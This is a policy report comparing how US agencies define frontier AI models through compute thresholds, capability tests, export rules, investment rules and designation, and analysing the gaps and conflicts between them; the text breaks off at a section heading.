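# Coordinating Federal Definitions of Frontier AI Models Across US Agencies

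## What does it mean to define a frontier model in federal law?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence models at a given time. AI companies, researchers and legislators use the term loosely, and the models it refers to keep changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Most had been out for less than six weeks when the memo was published. Such models write software, reason through long problems and operate other computer programs. Governments worry about them because a model that can find software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and because developers often learn what a new model can do only after training it.

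The United States has no single regulator for AI. Export-control officials, a standards institute, an intelligence agency and several other bodies each have some reason to single out the most advanced models, and each works under its own laws and orders. Several have defined which models count as frontier models, or have orders to do so, and their definitions differ. Coordinating federal definitions means getting these bodies to agree on one definition, or at least to make their separate definitions compatible.

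### Why a rule needs a definition

A rule that covers only the most advanced AI systems needs a more precise definition than a rule that covers all of them, because somebody has to decide whether it applies to each model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the effects of a vague definition. Some companies spend money complying with a rule that does not apply to them, while others break a rule that does and face penalties. Vagueness also leads to more lawsuits over the rule's scope and leaves the public less protected from the risk that prompted it.

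A federal definition of a frontier model determines which developers a law or order covers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies developing a "dual-use foundation model" (the order's term for a powerful general model that could threaten security) to report to the Commerce Department. In Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, which is voluntary and concerns cyber capabilities, President Trump asked developers of a "covered frontier model" to give the government 30 days with the model before other trusted partners receive it (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some bills in Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A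 developer whose model falls outside these definitions avoids only the special duties and is still subject to ordinary law, such as the law on fraud or computer crime.

Officials can avoid defining a frontier model by dealing with a list of companies instead. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the six companies that met the White House in December to discuss its AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. But a company that has not signed has no obligations under the accord, however powerful its model.

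### Who writes a definition, and who can change it

Federal definitions take three legal forms. Congress writes a statutory definition into law, and only another act of Congress can change it. An agency writes a regulatory definition into a rule, under authority from Congress. The agency can later amend the rule, and Congress can override it. The President can also put a definition in an executive order, which he or a successor can change by issuing another order.

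The executive order is the quickest of these and the least durable. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, including its definition of a dual-use foundation model, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months.

Agencies normally change a definition through "notice and comment" under the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives agencies' own estimates of how long this takes, which range from six months to more than four years, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Even 1.5 years is slow for a field whose leading models are replaced within months. A minor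 change, such as an addition to a list of regulated models, might go faster. An agency can also skip steps for "good cause." In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on advanced AI chips.

Congress can influence this timetable by setting deadlines or by authorizing interim final rules, which an agency issues before taking public comments. It can also write a general definition itself and tell an agency to fill in the rest. The federal pesticide law does this with the word "pest," which includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one. Executive Order 14110 similarly described dangerous abilities in broad terms, told the Commerce Department to write and keep updating the technical conditions, and set a numerical threshold to use in the meantime.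 An agency's definition is also more likely to survive a court challenge when Congress has explicitly granted the power to write it.

A statute can adopt an outside technical standard and follow it as it changes. A regulation can also adopt one, but Van Arsdale and Frazier point out that the agency must name a particular version. An agency that defined frontier models by their score on somebody else's test would therefore probably need a new rule each time the test's makers revised it.

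### How to count training compute

Executive Order 14110 set a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. A language model consists largely of parameters, numerical values that training adjusts, and its training text comes in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to produce a prediction. It performs about four more per parameter to work out how the values should change. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

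training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters (10^12) and is trained on 17 trillion tokens of text (1.7 × 10^13). The total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26, just over the 10^26 threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would be 9.6 × 10^25, just under. A user would be unlikely to notice any difference between the two models, but under Executive Order 14110's placeholder definition, only the first model's developer would have had to report.

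The formula is rough. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and the formula counts only that fraction. It also leaves out later training stages such as reinforcement learning, in which developers have the model attempt problems and reward good answers. Those stages can add a lot of computing, so a careful definition has to specify whether they count.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training begins and an auditor can check it afterwards. But as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out, compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models, because better training methods let developers build them with fewer operations. It can also cover models that are no longer near the frontier, because training budgets grow. Sexton, drawing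 on work by the research group Epoch AI, writes that only a handful of models are believed to have passed 10^26 operations, and cites a projection of 239 by 2030.

Export-control officials faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon reached the limit, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly. The measure itself eventually became obsolete, and for several years the controls had little effect.

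### Four kinds of test

Compute is one of four kinds of test that lawmakers and officials have used or proposed. Each requires different information, which becomes available at different points in a model's life.

| Test | What somebody has to measure | When the test can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The number of operations in training | Before training, from an estimate; afterwards, from a count |
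| Capability threshold | Performance on a dangerous or difficult task, such as breaking into computer systems | After training, whether before or after release |
| Developer-based test | The company's revenue or AI spending | At any time, even before the company starts on a model |
| Designation | Whatever evidence the law or order tells an official to weigh | Once the official has that evidence, usually after training |

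Each test's usefulness depends on when it can be applied. If a rule requires a developer to guard its computers against theft during a training run, the developer has to know at the start whether the rule applies. It cannot use a capability threshold to determine this because there is no finished model to test, though the same threshold works well for a rule about release.

A capability threshold directly targets the ability that worries people, so better training methods do not make it obsolete. But capability is harder to measure than a count of operations, which leaves testers little room to disagree. Executive Order 14110's main definition included the phrase "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security," and two competent testers could disagree about whether a given model qualifies.

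A developer-based test is easy to apply, since the figures are in the company's accounts. But because it measures the company rather than its models, it may cover a rich firm with an unremarkable model and miss a small firm that has trained a very capable one on a modest budget. Drafters sometimes pair it with a test of the models themselves for this reason.

Designation leaves the decision to a named official. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides using classified tests and consults the White House, the Pentagon and others, as eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* reports. An official can respond to a surprising model faster than an agency can write a rule, but developers cannot tell from a published text whether their models are covered. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order does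 not define "advanced cyber capabilities" and that the meaning will apparently be settled in the classified process. Developers may ask the government whether a model is in scope.

Drafters can also combine tests, and joining them with "or" rather than "and" changes which models are covered. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered a model if its training passed 10^26 operations or if it could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model that had passed that threshold. The final version required both 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million. The early version would have kept covering powerful models as training became more efficient, while the final version would have excluded some models above 10^26 operations as computing became cheaper.

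### Which agencies have a stake

BIS licenses exports of advanced chips, so it is concerned with who gets the computing power to train a frontier model. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 about Chinese developers who rent that power from overseas data centers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also part of Commerce, develops technical standards and guidance, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models, sometimes in voluntary cooperation with their developers. The NSA, an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, leads the classified testing under Executive Order 14409.

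The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian federal networks and critical infrastructure, and needs early warning of models that could help someone attack them. The Treasury Department leads a new clearinghouse for information on AI-related vulnerabilities and a voluntary framework through which companies are to disclose their models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law. In October, President Trump named its chairman and the director of national intelligence to lead the White House's AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, guides how agencies buy and use AI. It also houses the office that reviews other agencies' important regulations before they take effect.

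BIS, the NSA and OMB would not arrive at the same test on their own. A BIS licensing officer wants a test that an exporter can calculate. The NSA is concerned with one family of abilities and would want to cover even a cheap model that has them. OMB guides federal purchasing, so its relevant unit may well be the product an agency buys, which can contain several models.

### A definition of AI, and none of a frontier model

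Congress has defined the broader term, "artificial intelligence," in a way that agencies can share. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401) defines it as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments." The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the rest of the definition, under which the system perceives its surroundings through machine and human inputs, turns those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and uses the models to produce options for information or action.

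The definition by its own terms governs only one chapter of the U.S. Code (2024), but it has spread because other measures, including Executive Order 14110, refer to it. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, notes that Congress also defined AI by reference to existing federal law in the section of the fiscal 2026 defense act that bars DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems. Existing law contains more than one definition, however. Aspen Digital discusses an older one, in the John S. McCain defense act, with five parts that include systems designed to think or act like humans and techniques such as machine learning.

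Section 9401 does not distinguish frontier models from other AI. It contains no measure of size, cost or capability, so a spam filter can meet its definition as easily as the most powerful model.

As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted a definition of a frontier model. The most likely place to find one would be the annual defense act, which has carried most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Shortly before the fiscal 2026 act passed, DefenseScoop (2025) described a provision for a Pentagon committee that would study technologies including "frontier and world models." That provision names a subject for study but puts no duty on any developer. Executive Order 14409 also lacks a definition, leaving officials to define its central term.

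Writing on December 4, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills, all still proposals. The next defense bill was also unfinished. Eastland reported the same week in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip-export measures to it and that the text could appear within days.

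## How do federal definitions of frontier models differ?

Congress has not defined frontier models, so the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury Department have written their own definitions. Most do not use the term "frontier model." They identify advanced models for separate purposes (a reporting duty, an export license, a ban on certain investments, an offer of early testing), and each uses a test chosen to suit its purpose. The oldest definition, in Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based its first two definitions on the order's figure of 10^26 operations.

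### The tests in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 contained a written description of the models it was aimed at and two numerical tests. Under the description, as the Federal Register (2023) published it, a dual-use foundation model had to meet all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally used self-supervision, meaning that it learned by predicting parts of its own training data and did not depend on human labels;
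- it had at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it was applicable across a wide range of contexts;
- it showed, or someone could easily modify it to show, high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and escaping human control through deception. The list was open-ended, so other dangerous tasks could count.

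The order's definition covered a model even if its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The phrase about easy modification meant that it also covered models whose dangerous skills would appear only after a little more training. But the parameter minimum excluded a model with 5 billion parameters, however dangerous it was.

The Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the director of national intelligence before setting the technical conditions for reporting. The interim threshold of 10^26 operations counted both integer operations (on whole numbers) and floating-point operations (which also handle fractions), so a developer could not fall below it by switching to whole-number arithmetic. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

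This interim threshold and the description did not always cover the same models. By the rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), training a biological model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations. That is enough to trigger reporting, although the model is too small to be a dual-use foundation model. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations might fit the whole description and still be exempt from reporting in the interim.

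The order's other numerical test concerned foreign customers of American cloud companies. President Biden directed Commerce to propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who rented their computers to train a large model that could be useful for malicious hacking. In the interim, a model met this description if its training required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second inside a single data center. At that capacity, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A training run of the same size spread over several smaller clusters would have exceeded the reporting threshold without meeting the cloud test. The cloud test also had no lower threshold for biological models, which fits its focus on hacking.

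### BIS's reporting proposal

BIS first collected the information through a mandatory survey that it sent to companies in January 2024. In a Federal Register notice that September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), BIS proposed making the reporting permanent. It quoted the order's description of a dual-use foundation model, kept the order's technical conditions, and promised to update them as the technology advanced.

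BIS added a reporting procedure. Each quarter, a company would notify BIS if it was training a model above the threshold or intended to within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that dropped below the threshold would still have to send seven quarterly reports affirming that nothing had changed. The six-month forecast would not have worked with a capability threshold.

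BIS based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, which allows the President to gather information from industry for national defense. It wanted to know which models the defense industry could rely on, how well developers protected them from theft, and whether adversaries might use them to build weapons. A company that met the definition would have to report to the government but could still release its model at any time. An overly broad test would therefore have given some companies unnecessary paperwork, which is much less harmful than wrongly blocking a release.

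The proposal never became a rule. BIS had not finalized it by mid-November 2024, according to a note on the copy in AGORA, the Emerging Technology Observatory's archive of AI policy documents (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). President Trump rescinded the underlying order two months later.

### The export control on model weights

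In January 2025, a week before the change of administration, BIS announced its "AI Diffusion Rule," which restricted exports of advanced chips and AI models. The rule added a new entry, 4E091, to the list of controlled goods and technologies to cover model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a model.

The basic test was again compute. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) describes the entry as covering closed-weight models (those whose developers keep the parameters private) trained with 10^26 or more operations. Exporters needed a license to send these models' weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would presumptively approve applications for eighteen foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and presumptively deny the rest.

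Open-weight models were exempt, and their progress also changed the test for closed ones. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. The effective threshold was therefore:

threshold for closed models = the larger of 10^26 and the compute used for the most advanced open-weight model

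If somebody published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would drop out of the controls without any action by BIS. The rationale was that licensing exports of a model achieves little when foreigners can download a bigger one. This was the only federal definition that updated automatically, though the update depended on how much computing was used to train open models, regardless of how capable they were.

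For closed models that a company builds by training an open model further, BIS compared the additional training with either 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher only when that open-weight model took more than 10^26 operations to train.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also extended the control to weights produced in foreign facilities that use controlled American chips or computers, including versions later fine-tuned (trained further for a particular use) or quantized (compressed by storing the parameters less precisely).

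Exporters had to classify their own models, which required knowing how much computing had gone into other developers' open-weight models. They could rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). ArentFox Schiff suggested that exporters might find the comparison with open-weight models difficult.

Companies never had to comply with the rule. Most of its requirements were due to start on May 15, 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it was withdrawing the rule, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The announcement did not itself repeal the regulation. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission,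 told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule, and planned a formal notice for later. The formal rescission came only in November 2026, as part of a different rule, so the government's most detailed definition of an advanced model stayed in regulation, unenforced, for eighteen months after the announcement.

### Treasury's investment tiers

The Treasury Department's definition is still in use. Its outbound-investment rule (31 CFR Part 850) restricts American investment in companies from "countries of concern," which means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Treasury worries that American money could speed up the development of military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities there (final rule, govinfo). The rule requires investors to report some investments to Treasury and prohibits others, with a list of exceptions (AGORA, *Outbound Investment Security Rule (U.S. Treasury)*).

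For AI, the category depends partly on compute. LexBlog gives the figures:

- more than 10^23 operations: the investor must notify Treasury;
- more than 10^24 operations, if the developer used primarily biological sequence data: Treasury prohibits the investment;
- more than 10^25 operations, for any other system: Treasury prohibits the investment.

Treasury's notification threshold of 10^23 operations covers models far below the frontier. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, seven times the threshold, yet the model is small enough to run on a good personal computer. The general prohibition starts at 10^25, a tenth of the figure in Executive Order 14110. The prohibition for biological models starts at ten times the order's figure for such models, although investors must already notify Treasury at 10^23. LexBlog suggests that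 the thresholds align with the European Union's AI Act, which also uses 10^25.

Treasury also prohibits some investments based on an AI system's purpose or use, regardless of compute. According to Robinson Cole, it bars investment in a company developing any AI system designed or used for military purposes, government intelligence or mass surveillance. A face-recognition program for a police state could fall under this rule with a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a chatbot.

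According to Pillsbury, a company can customize or fine-tune a third party's model strictly for internal, non-commercial use without triggering notification or prohibition, provided it does not intend the model for certain sensitive purposes. These include military use, surveillance, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a computer system) and the control of robots. Treasury had not specified exactly what "internal, non-commercial use" means.

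Investors apply these tests themselves, using what they can learn about the foreign company, and no official designates models. The figures above come from Treasury's original final rule. Treasury can change them by amending the rule, and it may have to revisit them because the fiscal 2026 defense act gave the investment program a new statutory basis and called for new regulations.

### Executive Order 14409 and its classified threshold

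President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, required a group of officials to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Section 3 gave them 60 days, until August 1, to do this and to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The order uses no figure for compute.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and other Pentagon representatives. Read literally, the phrase refers to determining the threshold. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interprets it as having the NSA decide which models meet the threshold, as does WSGR Data Advisor. In practice the difference may be small, since the agency that sets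 a secret threshold is probably the only one that can apply it.

The order gives Commerce less authority. The group must consult the Secretary, acting through the director of NIST, among other officials on the tests and the voluntary framework, but the NSA director does not have to consult the Secretary about the determination. According to Washington Technology, an earlier draft did not mention NIST in this role, so the final text gives Commerce's technical staff a firmer place than they might have had. WSGR Data Advisor still expects the reviews to operate as an intelligence function, outside the civilian agencies that usually set standards.

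Commerce and the intelligence agencies have disputed who should evaluate models, and there is a practical case for each. Commerce's CAISI publishes some of its test results, so developers can check and challenge them. For example, Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* reports that CAISI found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be roughly eight months behind the frontier in 2026. The NSA can use its knowledge of real attacks to build tests, but publishing those tests would show attackers and developers what it looks for.

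The order uses the term "covered frontier model" for both caution and defense. The government's 30 days of early access to these models is a precaution. For defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security must help agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A hospital might therefore want a model to have the designation, even though officials are cautious about the release of such models.

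Officials can share their assessments with developers and researchers. Section 3 does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Officials have not published the framework that followed in August. It reportedly covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose a national-security risk and excludes open models. If so, it is narrower than the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. The exclusion would fit the voluntary scheme in one respect, because a developer that publishes its weights cannot limit who uses the model next. A period of access for "trusted partners" would therefore be much less useful after release, though the 30 days before release could still help. Without the framework's text, developers cannot tell how officials decide that a model is state of the art, a standard that gets harder to meet with every new release.

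### Export controls by letter, and by the data center

Ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce restricted two frontier models by name. According to Mondaq, it sent Anthropic an unpublished letter on June 12, 2026, requiring export licenses before the company could offer its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person anywhere. Commerce reportedly relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on existing controls over military-intelligence uses. A second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners. Access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions when Mondaq described the episode in July.

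Commerce relied on designation alone. It published no threshold or description, so another developer could not have compared its own model with the two on the list. The letter also covered more than the abandoned entry 4E091, which controlled the export of weights, because it applied to making the models available at all. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 did not bar the letter. The section provides no authority for mandatory licensing, but the order's general provisions expressly preserve the authority Commerce has under other laws.

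BIS's rule of November 2026, a published regulation, sets a numerical threshold for computing hardware rather than AI models. It requires a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries in a restricted group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance." BIS calculates this by multiplying each chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is working on, then adding the results.

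The limit can be compared roughly with the thresholds for models. With 8-bit numbers, 12 million units is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. Hardware running constantly at that speed would perform:

- 10^23 operations in about 19 hours;
- 10^25 operations in about 77 days;
- 10^26 operations in a little over two years.

Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so they would take longer. A Chinese company could rent computing power just under BIS's limit and, within a day or two, train a model that passes Treasury's notification threshold. The two figures describe different classes of developer, but neither agency made a mistake, since BIS limits the supply of computing power and Treasury monitors the flow of money.

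The rule addresses models in one provision, which adds a license requirement for using remote access to train or supply models for companies in the restricted countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). BIS attached no separate test of the model's size or ability to this provision. The provision exempts any "commercial recommender system," which is used only to rank, filter or suggest products and content. Systems that generate new content do not qualify for the exemption. This is the only type of AI system that WilmerHale describes the rule as defining. The rule therefore treats chatbots differently from recommender systems but does not distinguish frontier models from ordinary chatbots.

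According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule is expected to be published and take effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027. The rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue it.

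### The White House accord

The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies avoids defining models by applying only to its six signatories. They would be an odd list of frontier model developers, because they include Nvidia, whose main business is chips, but no Chinese developers, not even those whose open-weight models Americans can download.

The accord still needs a way to identify the work it covers, because a company like Google runs thousands of AI systems and an external auditor cannot examine them all. The milestones that officials and the companies discussed on December 3 refer to "critical areas" but do not define them. Until somebody does, each company and its auditor could choose a different scope, and two audits might not be comparable. The White House's AI task force, which President Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, would be a natural body to define them.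 "Super intelligence" is not a legal category either, so developers cannot use the term to determine which systems are covered.

Another definition could come from an independent regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump's December order on state AI laws, directed the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would have to specify the models it covers. The order also directed the FTC to explain how consumer-protection law applies to AI models, but the FTC can do this without singling out advanced models because the law on deception applies to products of any size.

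### The definitions side by side

The table includes the November 2026 chip rule for comparison, although the rule does not define a class of models. "Operations" means training compute unless the entry refers to hardware.

| Source and purpose | Test | Main exclusions | Who decides, and how it changes | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, description (2023): identify models that could threaten security | Broad training data, self-supervision, tens of billions of parameters, wide use, high performance at dangerous tasks | Smaller and specialized models; safeguards do not exempt a model | President, by a new order | Rescinded January 2025 |
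| Executive Order 14110, interim threshold (2023): reports to Commerce | More than 10^26 operations; more than 10^23 for biological data | Models below the figures, whatever their abilities | Commerce, after consulting four other officials | Rescinded January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110, cloud test (2023): reports on foreign customers | More than 10^26 operations, on a very large cluster in one data center | Training spread over smaller clusters | Commerce | Rescinded January 2025 |
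| BIS reporting proposal (2024): quarterly reports | The order's description and technical conditions | As in the order | Companies assess themselves; BIS updates the conditions | Never finalized |
| BIS entry 4E091 (January 2025): export licenses for weights | Closed weights, 10^26 operations or more | Open-weight models; closed models with less compute than the leading open one | Exporters classify their own models; the threshold rises with open models | Unenforced from May 2025; formally rescinded November 2026 |
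| Treasury, 31 CFR Part 850: investment in Chinese AI | Notify above 10^23; prohibited above 10^25, or 10^24 for biological data; separate tests of use | Some internal, non-commercial adaptation of another company's model | Investors assess the company; Treasury amends the rule | In force; new regulations due under the fiscal 2026 defense act |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026): voluntary early access and cyber defense | Classified threshold for cyber capabilities | None in the order; the unpublished framework reportedly excludes open models | NSA director, after consulting other officials | In force, voluntary |
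| Commerce letters to Anthropic (June 2026): export licenses | Two models, by name | Certain trusted partners | Commerce, by letter | Eased for Fable 5 in July; Mythos 5 still restricted that month |
| White House accord (September 2026): internal controls and audits | Signature by the company; "critical areas" undefined | Every company that has not signed | The White House and the signatories | In effect, voluntary |
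| BIS remote-access rule (November 2026): licenses for chips | Data center supplies more than 12 million units of processing performance to restricted companies | Commercial recommender systems, if the exporter reports them | Exporters and data centers assess themselves; BIS can add cases by notice | Interim rule in force; comments open until January 2027 |

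## How do different definitions leave gaps or create conflicts?

Two agencies can both use a threshold of 10^26 operations and still cover different models, because they may count training differently, exempt different models or check at different times. There is a gap when a model poses the risk that a set of rules is aimed at but meets no agency's definition. There is an overlap when a model meets several definitions. Most overlaps only create extra paperwork, but an overlap becomes a conflict when the duties contradict each other or nobody could perform them all.

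### Models, training runs, clusters and deals

Only some of the federal definitions describe a model. Treasury's rule covers investments, the White House accord covers companies, and BIS's November 2026 rule covers chip shipments to data centers.

BIS's 2024 reporting proposal covered training runs and computing clusters separately. Its text on govinfo would have required a company to report any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and a network faster than 300 gigabits per second linking its machines, even if nobody had trained a model on it. If an American developer rented such a cluster from a cloud company for a training run above 10^26 operations, both companies would have had to report, giving BIS two filings about one model. Only the developer would have had to report if it had rented a cluster with half the threshold speed, which could in theory reach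 10^26 operations in about 23 days.

Treasury's rule applies to companies developing an "AI system," which includes any software operating wholly or partly on an AI model. According to the rule's preamble on govinfo, using someone else's model does not count as developing a system, but substantially modifying it does, for example, by removing its safeguards. A Chinese software firm that did this and sold the result would be a developer under Treasury's rule even if it had never trained a model from scratch.

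Agencies can also use the same words to mean different things. In AGORA's copy of the investment rule, Treasury warns that security circumstances may lead to "differing interpretations of the same or similar language" even among its own related regulations.

### Which computing counts as training

Agencies that use a compute threshold have to agree on what counts as an operation. BIS's proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which matches the rule of thumb for estimating training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. An agency that counted the pair as one operation would get half the total for the same training run.

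BIS's chip rule uses a different unit again, because it multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers has the same processing performance under the rule in both cases, but it would bring a model to 10^26 operations in half the time with 8-bit numbers.

The agencies have only partly specified which stages of training count. BIS's 2024 proposal defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and named reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. The Faegre Drinker law firm note *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* reports that, for the export control on model weights, later fine-tuning counted but collecting and curating the training data did not.

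Neither definition makes clear whether the computing used to generate synthetic data counts. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and generating that text can take a lot of computing. An agency could treat that computing as part of training or as data collection. A commenter on Treasury's draft rule asked the department to count the computing used to "generate inputs" for a system. Treasury replied that its thresholds refer to the combined computing power required to train the system, and gave examples that did not include generated data. Reinforcement learning raises a similar problem. The model produces many attempts at a task before it learns from them, and BIS's definition did not specify whether the computing used for those attempts counts.

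Treasury was clearer than BIS about distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Treasury counts the operations used to train both models, while BIS's proposal counted the operations in a training run and had no rule for adding those used to train the larger model. When a company merges several models into one system, Treasury also adds up the operations used to train all of them.

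These choices can determine whether a rule applies. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for a new model's initial training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. An older model generated some of the new model's training text, which took 2 × 10^25 operations. The new model was also trained to imitate a larger one, whose own training took 2 × 10^26.

| What the agency counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
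|---|---|---|
| Initial training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Initial training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Both of these, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| All of these, plus training the larger model | 3.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

All four totals are correct, so more careful measurement would not settle the matter. The developer needs to know which total the agency wants.

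BIS's wording was also hard to apply because it covered "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning a month later, it might have had to report them, depending on whether the two stages counted as one run.

The definitions disagree most about fine-tuned models. Suppose the most advanced open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. A company trains it further with 10^24 operations and sells the result as a closed model.

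- Treasury tells companies that derive a system from another one to consider the combined computing power. That gives 2.01 × 10^26, about twenty times its threshold for prohibiting investment.
- Under the export control on weights, as National Law Review describes it, only the additional training mattered. The limit in this case would have been 25 percent of 2 × 10^26, or 5 × 10^25, so the model would have been exempt.
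- Under BIS's reporting proposal, the company conducted a run of 10^24 operations and would have had nothing to report.

Each result suits its agency's purpose. Treasury wants to know what abilities American money would support, wherever they came from. Export officials saw little point in controlling a model when anyone could download nearly all of it.

### Exclusions

The same reasoning explains why the export control exempted open-weight models. AGORA's copy of the AI Diffusion Rule states that none of its conditions for overseas data centers prevents the intentional publication of model weights. Executive Order 14110 and Treasury's rule had no such exemption.

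An exclusion that suits one purpose can leave a gap when officials adopt it for another. An export license is pointless once a model's weights are public, but the model is no less useful to criminals, who can remove its safeguards. Because the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 reportedly excludes open models, a hospital's security staff could face attacks that use a capable open-weight model the framework never covered.

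### Timing and updates

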